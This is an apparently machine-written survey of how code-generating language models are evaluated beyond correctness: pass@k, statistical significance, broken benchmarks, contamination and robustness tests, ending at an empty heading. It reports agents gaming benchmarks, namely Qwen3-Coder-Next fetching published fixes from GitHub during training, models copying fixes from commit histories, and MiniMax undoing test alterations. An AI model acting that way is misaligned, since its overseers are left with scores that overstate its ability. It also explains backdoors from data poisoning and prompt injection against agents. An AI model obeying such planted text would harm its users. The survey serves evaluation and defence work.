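# Comparing the robustness, security, privacy and explainability of code-generating language models

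## What code models are and which properties matter besides correctness

A code model is a large language model that people use to write, complete or analyse source code. Some are general chat models that can also program, and others received extra training on code. Programmers use them through tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside an editor, and Claude Code, which takes whole assignments from the command line. Researchers mostly rank the models by correctness, which they measure by setting programming tasks and counting how many of the resulting programs pass tests. But a program that passes all its tests can still let an intruder into a database, and a model with a high score may reproduce somebody's password from its training data or fail when a user rewords the request. *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models*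 (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research on such failings and groups it under the six properties in its title.

### How a code model learns and writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a run of spaces. During pre-training, it is trained on an enormous body of text and code to predict the next token at every position. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to increase $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$, the probability it assigns to the actual next token given the tokens before it. Many code models are also trained on a task that *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a broad survey of the field, calls fill-in-the-middle. The model receives the beginning and end of a passage and has to produce the missing part, as when a programmer needs code inserted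 halfway down a function.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on narrower data. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, a set of GPT models with up to 12 billion weights, fine-tuned on 159 GB of Python from 54 million public GitHub repositories. A version of Codex powered the early Copilot. Developers now usually add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers to sample requests, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a computer runs the attempt against tests, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

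Developers of the leading coding models have added a stage called mid-training between pre-training and fine-tuning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's data for this stage: whole repositories, pull requests (proposed changes and their discussion), build logs and a small share of recorded agent sessions. Training one model on 500 billion tokens of this data raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports to resolve, from 60.7 to 64.5 per cent after identical fine-tuning.

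Each training stage can introduce different problems. Pre-training uses public code, which anyone can publish and which contains other people's secrets and mistakes. Reinforcement learning on tests rewards only passing the tests, unless developers add other goals. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026), for example, describes training tasks in which the model had to write secure code or repair a vulnerability.

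To write a program, a trained model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. It doesn't run or check the program as part of this procedure. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. Chen and colleagues found that a low temperature (0.2) worked well when the model had one attempt at a task, and a higher one (0.8) when it had a hundred, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. The same prompt can produce a sound program on one run and a faulty one on the next, so a single sample is weak evidence of how well a model performs.

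### From completion to coding agents

In code completion, a model receives a prompt and generates code once, and a person decides what to do with the result. A coding agent is a code model run in a loop, where it reads files, runs commands and edits a project over many steps. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle for the company's own agent, which now carries the Codex name. The surrounding software, called a harness or scaffold, assembles a prompt, and the model outputs a tool request, such as a command that runs the tests. The software executes the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. According to InfoQ (2026), the opening prompt contains general rules, a list of available tools, information about the local machine and files such as AGENTS.md, where a project's maintainers leave guidance for agents.

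The agent loop can run for many steps. During reinforcement learning of Qwen3-Coder-Next, the average number of steps per task rose from 50 to 130. The model also began fetching the published fix from GitHub with ordinary version-control commands instead of writing its own. The Qwen Team had already removed the obvious routes to the answer, and then had to block any command that combined a repository link with a network tool. A completion model can't fetch a fix this way, delete a directory, or follow instructions in a file that its user never opened.

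### How pass@k measures correctness

The standard measure of correctness is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests for a task. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n programs per task, where n is at least k, and counting the number c that pass:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

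The fraction is the share of possible groups of k programs in which every program fails. Suppose a model writes five programs for one task and two pass, so n = 5 and c = 2. Three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 = 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For k = 1 the formula gives 2/5, or 0.4. The symbol in front of the bracket means an average over tasks, so if the same model fails all five attempts at a second task, its pass@2 over both tasks is 0.35.

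Chen and colleagues warn against computing 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64 from the single-attempt rate of 0.4, because this estimate is biased, and too low on average.

The score depends heavily on k. On HumanEval, the set of 164 hand-written Python problems released with the measure, Codex solved 28.8 per cent with one attempt per problem and 70.2 per cent with a hundred. But someone has to find the correct program among the hundred, so the one-attempt figure is closer to what a user without tests can expect. Any weakness in the tests also makes the score less reliable, as *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) points out, and HumanEval has an average of only 7.7 tests per problem. Success rates on HumanEval have since passed 95 per cent, so it now barely distinguishes between good models.

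### The six properties

Robustness is a model's ability to stay correct and consistent when its input changes slightly. In the standard example, a model correctly flags a piece of code as vulnerable but changes its answer when someone renames a local variable, which has no effect on what the code does. Newer models have a similar problem. The Qwen Team tested whether models could request tools in the formats of five different scaffolds, and GPT-5.2 got the format right in 84 per cent of cases on one scaffold and 14 per cent on another. The benchmark is the Qwen Team's own and its own model does well on it, so the ranking deserves some caution, but bias in the benchmark probably doesn't explain a 70-point gap within a single model.

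Security, as Yang and colleagues define it, concerns malicious manipulation of the model. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker might fill repositories with vulnerable code and use fake accounts to make them look popular, so that they end up in a training set. A model trained on such data may carry a backdoor, meaning it behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then produces the code the attacker wanted.

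Privacy means protecting information that its owners did not mean to disclose, whether the model's weights, its training data or personal details in that data. A model breaches privacy when it completes a configuration file with a real person's email address or a working password.

Explainability is the ability to understand how a model arrives at its output. Two explanation techniques may give a developer incompatible reasons why a model classified a function as defective, with no obvious way to choose between them.

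Efficiency is the time, memory and energy a model uses in training and use. CodeBERT, an early code model, occupies 481 MB and takes about 1.5 seconds per input on a desktop processor. Yang and colleagues cite 50 MB as a sensible upper limit for an editor plug-in. Many current models far exceed that limit, and attention has shifted to how much of a model must run at once. Qwen3-Coder-Next, for example, has 80 billion weights and activates 3 billion of them at each step.

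Usability is how easily people can learn and use a tool, and how much it helps them get work done. A completion tool that proposes twenty lines when only six are relevant can waste its user's time, even if the code is correct.

### Two meanings of "security"

Research on the security of code models covers both attacks on the models and vulnerabilities in the code they generate, which can arise without an attacker. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses the attacks, reviewing 68 papers and organising them by attack and defence. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) examines the generated code. It gave coding agents realistic tasks and found that around 80 per cent of the solutions that passed the functional tests contained a vulnerability. Training for better reasoning had improved the correctness of the agents' code much more than its security.

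A model's resistance to attack and the security of the code it writes are different properties, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other. A model that nobody has tampered with can write insecure code because it learned from insecure code. A model with a backdoor could still do well on a benchmark of secure programming, because the benchmark's prompts don't contain the trigger. The two properties are linked when an attacker poisons a model so that it will write vulnerable programs. Yang and colleagues define security as resistance to attack, yet their introduction illustrates the general problem with a finding about generated code, that roughly 40 per cent of Copilot's programs contained vulnerabilities.

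Robustness overlaps with security when the model is the victim of an attack. Suppose a model screens proposed code changes for vulnerabilities, and harmlessly renaming identifiers changes its verdict. A tester would record this weakness as a robustness failure, but it becomes a security failure when an intruder chooses the names to get harmful code past the model. Yang and colleagues concede that robustness "can be considered as part of security" but treat it separately because so many studies address it. Their search terms for robustness include "attack". A later security review, *SoK* (2025), lists weak robustness against adversaries among the security issues. The most workable distinction is between changes to the input of a finished model, which test robustness, and changes to its training data, which are poisoning. Without such a distinction, an evaluator can easily count one experiment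 under both robustness and security.

### The review behind the six-part comparison

The manuscript by Yang and colleagues is dated October 2023, but its last search took place on 15 February 2024 and later papers cite it as a 2024 work. The main search, on 2 December 2023, used DBLP, a computer science bibliography. Each query combined a word for code, a word for models or learning, and a word for one property. Two of the reviewers independently judged titles and abstracts, and the first three reviewers settled disagreements. The reviewers then followed references backwards and forwards for eight rounds, until they found no new papers. About a third of the collected papers were preprints.

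| Property | Papers counted | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 27 | Models have low robustness; few studies test code generation, and defences scale poorly |
| Security | 16 | Poisoned data is a real threat, and detection methods miss the stealthier attacks |
| Privacy | 16 | Models can leak emails, passwords and IP addresses; nobody knows how well the remedies work |
| Explainability | not stated | Techniques contradict one another, and most work concerns classification |
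| Efficiency | 21 | Most work fine-tunes a small share of the weights; compression gets less attention |
| Usability | 20 | Effects on productivity are mixed, and few proposed improvements reach a practical test |

The review's counts are inconsistent. It gives the number of properties as seven but names only six, and the list in its conclusion reaches seven by including privacy twice. The number of papers is 146 in the abstract and 215 in the conclusion. Adding the 51 papers on older models that the reviewers set aside brings the 146 to only 197. The total is also given as 146 both before and after the reviewers followed references, a step that supposedly added 23 papers. The published counts, including 11 general papers, sum to 111, which would leave 35 of the 146 for explainability, yet the review describes robustness, with 27, as the most studied property. These inconsistencies don't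 undermine the findings, but they make the counts a poor guide to how much attention each property has received.

In their review, Yang and colleagues report little about how the properties relate to one another. They write that the effect of efficiency gains on robustness and security "remains unclear". They also found no study that had measured whether removing sensitive data from a training set works, or how it affects the other properties.

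The review's largest gap is coding agents. Its studies cover systems from CodeBERT to models such as StarCoder, along with Copilot and ChatGPT as they stood by early 2024. Only a few of the robustness studies tested large models that generate code, and the usability studies mainly concern completion tools and chatbots. The attacks covered reach the model through its training data or its prompt. An agent can also encounter a hostile instruction in a web page halfway through a task, or a password in the project it is working on. The six definitions extend to such cases with little change, but the review's evidence doesn't cover them.

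*Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) raises a different objection, which is that the review evaluates models, but a model that can produce good code in principle may not do so in practice. Other researchers have studied the generated code directly. The search terms of *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) include readability, maintainability, running time and energy use as well as vulnerabilities. As a result, "efficiency" can also refer to either the model or the code it generates. *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve existing projects, uses the word for the speed of the generated program, which Yang and colleagues leave out of their definition. A compressed model might respond faster but write slower programs.

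## Choosing the models, attackers and baselines for a fair comparison

Two tests of the same code model can give different results because one gave the attacker more access, used larger tasks or allowed the model more attempts. An evaluator comparing several properties has to make these choices before the first run and keep to them.

### What the attacker can reach

Anyone who uses a hosted model has black-box access, meaning they can send it inputs and read its outputs. An attacker with white-box access also has the weights and can use them to compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the output. The attacker can then use the gradients to choose damaging edits instead of searching by trial and error. Yang and colleagues also include knowledge of the training data and training algorithm in white-box access.

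Gradient-based attacks are usually stronger, so the same model will tend to look less robust in a white-box test. But keeping the weights private offers only limited protection. Adversarial examples are inputs changed to make a model fail without changing what the inputs mean. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which adversarial examples built with the gradients of a small code model also fooled several larger ones.

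Other attackers poison the training data without touching the finished model. If the model runs as an agent, an attacker can also use prompt injection, which means leaving instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read, in the hope that it follows them as if they came from its user.

The attacker's goal also matters. A model that predicts who wrote a program is easier to fool if any wrong name counts as a success than if the attacker must make it name a particular programmer.

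### What to score and what to hold fixed

A scored task can be a function, a file or a whole repository. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks of all three sizes. The share of the agents' code that worked fell from function tasks to repository tasks, but the share that was both working and secure did not. A result at one size is therefore weak evidence about results at another.

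The settings to record include the checkpoint (the exact version of the weights), the temperature, the number of samples and the tools. A product name doesn't identify a checkpoint, because companies update commercial models. Agents need further limits. Wu and colleagues fixed the scaffold versions, allowed 500 turns and one attempt per task, cut off the network and ran every model at its highest reasoning effort. But five of their models ran under Claude Code and GPT-5.6-Sol ran under Codex, so GPT-5.6-Sol's results reflect a different scaffold as well as a different model.

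There may be no neutral choice of scaffold, since a shared one can handicap a model that learned other tool formats. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) ran seven frontier models in one harness but gave each the tool interface its own developer provides. An evaluator can at least check the set-up against a known result, as the Center for AI Safety did in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by reproducing OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4.

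Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all variation in scores. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware, the test environment and the grading procedure as causes. The baseline for any fix should therefore be the same checkpoint without the fix, rerun under the same settings, rather than a score from a launch announcement.

It also helps to grade some answers whose correct score is already known. Pigott checked that each reference solution scored 1.0 and that an untouched repository scored 0. A do-nothing baseline is especially useful for security tests, because a program that does nothing usually passes them all.

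### Why published results come from different models

The access a test needs largely determines which models researchers can study. To measure membership inference (guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data), they have to know what the training data contained. Haque, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Impacts Privacy Risk on LLMs for Code?*, excluded ChatGPT, Codex and Code Llama because their developers don't disclose this. They used Pythia, CodeGen and GPT-Neo, which were trained on the Pile, a documented public dataset. They tested these models on 1,000 samples from the training data and 1,000 from outside it. The Pythia models had between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights.

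A secure-coding benchmark only needs a model's output, so it can include the strongest commercial agents. Robustness defences usually involve retraining, which is expensive, and researchers have mostly tried them on small models.

| Property | Typical models tested | Access needed | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and five other frontier models | Queries through an agent harness | November 2026, Pigott |
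| Robustness | CodeBERT and other small models; few large generators | Queries, or weights for gradient attacks | Studies to early 2024, Yang and colleagues |
| Resistance to poisoning | CodeBERT and other models that researchers can retrain | Training data | Studies to early 2024, Yang and colleagues |
| Security of generated code | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and four other frontier models | Queries, and a place to run the code | October 2026, Wu and colleagues |
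| Privacy | Pythia, CodeGen, GPT-Neo | Known training data and the model's token probabilities | 2025, Haque and colleagues |
| Explainability | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5, CodeGen | Weights for studies of attention; queries for some other methods | Studies to early 2024, Yang and colleagues |
| Efficiency | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT | Weights | Studies to early 2024, Yang and colleagues |
| Usability | Copilot and similar assistants | A working product and participants | Studies to early 2024, Yang and colleagues |

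A comparison assembled from these rows would use robustness results from CodeBERT, privacy results from Pythia and security results from Claude Fable 5, so it wouldn't show how any single model performs on all three properties. The models differ in size, age and training, and any of these could explain an apparent conflict between properties. The measures differ too. Haque and colleagues scored code completion with CodeBLEU, which measures how closely the output resembles a reference program, so their figures aren't comparable with a pass rate.

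A researcher has to measure two properties on the same model to show that improving one worsens the other. Haque and colleagues did this for task performance and privacy. An evaluator covering all the properties could run every test on one open model with documented training data, and include frontier agents in the tests that need only query access. Tests on the open model can show that a conflict occurs, but not that it occurs in the frontier agents.

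### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a model passes 82 of HumanEval's 164 problems, or 50 per cent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a sample from a larger population of possible problems. On that view the pass rate p from n problems has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{164}} \approx 0.039$$

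The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors (about 7.7 points) either way, from 42.3 to 57.7 per cent. If a second model attempts a different set of 164 problems, its error adds to the first model's, and the gap between their scores has to reach about 11 points (1.96 × √2 × 3.9) to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

Giving both models the same problems makes the test more sensitive, because hard problems tend to defeat both of them. The variance of the difference between models A and B is

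$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

and the covariance is large when the models succeed and fail on the same problems.

For example, suppose both models pass 74 problems, both fail 62, A alone passes 8 and B alone passes 20. B leads by 94 to 82, or 7.3 points. A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.18, so a gap this large could easily be chance. The exact McNemar test uses only the 28 problems on which the models differ. If each model were equally likely to be the one that passes, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur 3.6 per cent of the time, so the same gap is significant under this test. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems, uses the exact McNemar test to compare models.

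Most pairs of models disagree more often than this invented pair. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs on many benchmarks and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to the variance of a single model's score. On HumanEval, that means a paired test needs a gap of about 8 points with one attempt per problem. Averaging many attempts by each model can reduce this to 2 to 4 points.

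Averaging repeated runs reduces the variation that comes from a model giving different answers to the same problem, but not the variation that comes from the choice of problems. Five runs of 100 tasks therefore give less information than one run of 500 different tasks, and the spread of scores across repeated runs understates the uncertainty. Averaging helps most when the models being compared are similar. In training runs that started from one checkpoint, Wang found that the error from the choice of SWE-bench Verified tasks was only about a sixth of the error from varying answers. A model before and after a small fix may behave similarly, in which case many attempts per task would be a good use of the budget.

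An evaluator also needs enough tasks to find a difference that exists. With a threshold of 8 points, a true 8-point difference reaches significance only about half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference δ, the approximate number of tasks is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\text{Var}(A-B)}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 780 tasks with one attempt each, assuming a variance of 0.25, which is typical when pass rates are near 50 per cent. HumanEval is far too small for this.

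Many published rankings depend on differences that are not statistically significant. On Pigott's 100 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7 per cent, and the difference was not significant even with five runs each. *DualGauge* (2025) reports secure-pass@1, the chance that a single program passes both the functional and the security tests. On its Python tasks, GPT-5 clearly outscored Codestral-22B, with 14.8 per cent (interval 10.6 to 19.3) against 3.7 per cent (1.6 to 6.1), but the intervals of the mid-ranked models overlap.

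Comparing more pairs of models makes false positives more likely. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Nine models make 36 pairs, and about two of these would show a significant difference by chance even if all the models were equal. After correcting for this, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

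The formula for the standard error is an approximation, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred tasks. It is fairly accurate at a 50 per cent pass rate but fails badly near zero. If a model leaks no passwords in 50 attempts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a true leak rate of 7 per cent would be compatible with that result. Exact binomial intervals avoid this problem.

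### Faulty tests and leaked answers

None of these calculations can correct for a test that rejects right answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, which experienced engineers had already screened for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks, which is about 82 tasks or 16 per cent of the full benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362.

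In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests checked for details that the task description didn't require. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra functionality. For example, one task describes a single bug but has tests for three. The best reported score was already 80.9 per cent. If nobody could solve the faulty tasks from their descriptions, the highest score possible without seeing the tests or solutions beforehand would be about 84 per cent.

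Some models had also been trained on the benchmark's problems or solutions. This is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid when a benchmark draws on public repositories. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, and all three reproduced fixes or descriptions from memory. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the audit doesn't show how much memorization raised the models' scores.

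Unfair tests increase the advantage of having memorized the original fix, because the fix contains details that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled the project release that introduced a parameter the tests required.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's designers tried to prevent contamination by using private code and code under copyleft licences, which they expected model developers to avoid. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4 per cent of the public tasks), and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per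 cent). OpenAI estimated that roughly 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Another audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, covered the whole set and estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of tasks were unsolvable. This estimate excludes tasks that are broken only because their tests are too lenient.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3 per cent, more than the share of sound tasks by either of OpenAI's counts, so the top model must have passed some broken ones. Lenient tests explain part of this, and copying may explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes a test by the coding-tool company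 Cursor in which Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent without the commit history and open internet access. An evaluator can prevent such copying during the test by removing the history and blocking the network. Contamination is harder to control because it happens during training, so an evaluator can only look for signs of it or use unpublished tasks, which is why Pigott held back 76 of 100 tasks.

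These faults distort comparisons in different ways. If 30 per cent of tasks are faulty and every model fails them, a 10-point gap on the sound tasks shrinks to 7 points overall. If one model has memorised more fixes than another, the gap can grow or reverse, and a paired test will show the wrong result as statistically significant.

Comparing a model with an altered version of itself is safer because both versions start with the same memorized answers. But a fix may erase some of those answers, which would lower the pass rate even if the model's programming ability hadn't changed. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and leakage checks, with a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Such a score would help here too, since a drop that persists on unpublished tasks can't come from the loss of memorized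 answers.

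## Measuring robustness to rewording and to harmless code changes

A robustness test compares a model's results on a set of tasks with its results on altered copies of the same tasks. The alterations have to leave the correct answer unchanged. If one accidentally changes the task, a model that correctly follows the altered instructions will look fragile, so an evaluator has to check the alterations before scoring.

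### Choosing the changes

Prompt changes can affect single characters, words or whole sentences. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) use nine kinds of change, including typos, altered capitalization, synonyms, a switch to the past or future tense, and back-translation (translating the prompt into another language and back).

Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, give an example of back-translation from MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. Task 792 asks for a function "to count the number of lists in a given number of lists". Translating the prompt into German and back changed "given" to "specified" and nothing else. From the original prompt, the model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote a loop that checks each item and counts the ones that are lists. From the altered prompt, it wrote a single line that returns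 the length of the whole input. (A quantised copy of the model, with its weights stored in fewer bits, wrote the loop both times.)

Both programs return 4 for the prompt's example, which contains four lists. They differ only when the input also contains something that isn't a list, such as a number. The rewording therefore turns a pass into a failure only if the tests include such an input.

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a library of 14 transformations for changing existing code. The table illustrates five of them, with mistakes that a careless implementation could make.

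| Change | Example | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | `total` becomes `amount` | The function already uses the new name |
| Reorder operands | `a + b` becomes `b + a` | Joining two strings in the other order gives a different string |
| Split a condition | `if a and b:` becomes two nested `if` statements | An `else` branch now runs in only one of the cases it should cover |
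| Restructure a loop | A `for` loop becomes a loop with an explicit iterator | The new loop handles an early exit differently |
| Add dead code | A block appears under a condition that is never true | The block looks so odd that it gives the test away |

### Checking that the meaning survives

An evaluator can test whether a code change is harmless by running the project's own tests before and after it. Mahmud and colleagues applied every transformation at every possible place in three Python projects, which had between 10,000 and 20,000 tests each, and no test result changed. This is good evidence that the transformations are harmless, although the tests may not exercise every rewritten line. The researchers checked the transformations one at a time and didn't retest each altered project, relying on the principle that a sequence of harmless changes is also harmless.

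Prompts have no equivalent check, and rewording can easily change their meaning, as it may in one of Liu and colleagues' illustrations. A HumanEval problem asks whether a list contains any two numbers closer together than a threshold. The reworded prompt asks the model to check that "any two numbers are closer together than the given threshold", which could mean every pair. The worked examples in the prompt rule out that reading, but a model that followed the sentence alone would fail for an understandable reason.

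*Brittlebench* (2026) reports a more drastic case, in which word-level changes to HumanEval prompts made performance collapse almost completely. The models had copied the altered words into their programs, which then wouldn't run. A HumanEval prompt contains the opening lines of a Python function as well as a description, so changes to the code can break a program even if the model understood the problem. Liu and colleagues changed only the natural-language parts.

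The altered task should also look natural. Renaming a variable to a random string doesn't change what the program does, but few programmers would choose such a name, so a failure reveals little about ordinary use. Coding agents may also notice the tampering. Mahmud and colleagues added decoys in some of their changes, using dead code that contained a keyword from the bug report. When a repository contained too many decoys, agents often detected them and reset the files, so the researchers limited how many files each type of decoy could affect.

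### Generating the variants

The simplest method is to apply changes at random. For each variant, Mahmud and colleagues drew three of the 14 transformations, chose files at random and rewrote 70 per cent of the eligible places in them. They always included the files that the correct fix has to edit, because the agent might never see changes made elsewhere.

Random variants measure how much ordinary variation lowers a model's performance. To find out what an attacker could do, a tester has to search for damaging changes. The resulting inputs are called adversarial examples. A greedy search, for instance, tries several new names for one variable, keeps the name that lowers performance most and moves on to the next variable. Yang and colleagues also list genetic algorithms and beam search, which keep several promising variants at once. A tester with white-box access can use gradients instead.

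Reports have to give the method for choosing the changes alongside the robustness score, because a model that loses 3 points under random changes might be as robust as one that loses 30 under a search for the most damaging changes. Random testing gives a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, since an attacker can always try random changes and keep the worst.

### Scoring the average and the worst case

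The usual average measure is the relative drop:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{pass@1}_{\text{original}} - \text{pass@1}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{pass@1}_{\text{original}}}$$

A relative drop of 20 per cent can describe a fall in pass rate from 90 to 72 per cent or from 10 to 8 per cent, so an evaluator should report the pass rates as well as the relative drop.

The worst-case pass rate counts a task only if the model solves it under every variant. The robustness benchmark ReCode, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes, uses five random variants for each type of change. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) gives the formula for s variants and n generated programs:

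$$\text{RP}_s\text{@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

This is the pass@k formula with r in place of c, where r counts only the generations that pass under all s variants. With one generation per variant and k = 1, it is the share of tasks that the model solves under every variant. Substituting this rate for the changed pass rate in the first formula gives the worst-case drop.

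The average and worst-case drops can differ widely. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks in their original wording and 57 under each of five rewordings. The average relative drop is 5 per cent. If the same three tasks fail each time, the worst-case drop is also 5 per cent. But if a different set of three tasks fails under each rewording, with no overlap, 15 of the original 60 fail at least once, and the worst-case drop is 25 per cent.

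An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If a rewording makes a model fail eight tasks it had passed and pass eight it had failed, the pass rate stays the same even though 16 results changed. ReCode therefore includes a flip rate, the share of results that change in either direction.

Worst-case scores also pick up random variation in the model's output. Suppose wording has no effect and a model passes each task 95 per cent of the time. Its chance of passing five times in a row is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, which looks like a worst-case drop of about 19 per cent. In *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark for web programming, running unchanged prompts four times and taking the worst result for each task reduced Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score from 67.0 to 53.6. An evaluator should run the original prompt as many times as there are variants, apply the same worst-case rule and compare the two results.

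For an average score, the runs go further if each one uses a new variant. If an evaluator can afford R runs on changed tasks and gives each variant K runs, the variance of the estimated pass rate is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

where σ² measures how much the variants differ in difficulty and ν is the average variation between runs on one variant. The variance is smallest when K = 1, which is why Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent once on each of 20 variants, and 20 times on the original. This design can't show that a particular variant is hard, since a single failure may be chance. Finding the hardest variants takes repeated runs on each.

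### Results for models and agents

An early study tested GitHub Copilot on pairs of differently worded descriptions of the same function. According to *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025), the researchers produced the rewordings with deep learning, heuristics and manual work. Copilot wrote different code in 46 per cent of cases, and Fang and colleagues report a 28 per cent gap in correctness between the variants. The gap is more informative, because different code can still be correct. Copilot now uses other models, so neither figure describes the current product.

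*TREAT* (2025) tested newer models on altered code, and all of them lost accuracy. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which answered without a reasoning stage, lost more than 20 per cent on average, while reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost much less. GPT-5 is also newer and more capable than GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Testing the same model with and without reasoning would be better. Pass rates also can't show where a chain of reasoning goes wrong. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) recommends tracking the model's uncertainty as it writes, to distinguish an early mistake from a gradual drift.

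The best evidence on agents comes from Mahmud and colleagues. They ran Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. They used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, for 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Success rates fell in 13 combinations, and six of those falls were statistically significant. Chance alone would probably produce fewer than one significant fall.

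The falls were small. The largest was 6.7 percentage points, for Opus in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. The significance tests cover only variation between runs on these 54 tasks, so a different selection of tasks could give a different average. The data can't identify the fragile tasks with confidence. Of 432 comparisons for individual tasks, 14 had a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero, fewer than the 22 or so that chance alone could produce.

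The models' robustness ranking depended on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent and 5.5 in OpenCode, while MiniMax lost 2.7 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 in OpenCode. A robustness score therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold, and an evaluator who changes the scaffold has to repeat the test.

Agents sometimes kept their success rate by doing more work. In all eight combinations, successful runs on SWE-bench Verified cost 4.0 to 22.9 per cent more on the altered repositories. The transcripts suggest some reasons for the extra work and the failures. Opus searched for a keyword from a bug report and was misled by decoys containing it. Kimi attributed a failing test to a piece of text that had been harmlessly split, and submitted a wrong fix. MiniMax found the alterations in the commit history and reversed them all, so its final edits were to the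 original code.

Memorization may explain part of the drop. OpenAI's audit found that Opus 4.5 could reproduce some SWE-bench Verified fixes from memory, and a fix remembered word for word may not fit a rewritten file. If so, some of the drop reflects an inflated score on the original code. Testing unpublished repositories in the same way would help show how much of the drop comes from memorization.

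### Obfuscated code and misleading comments

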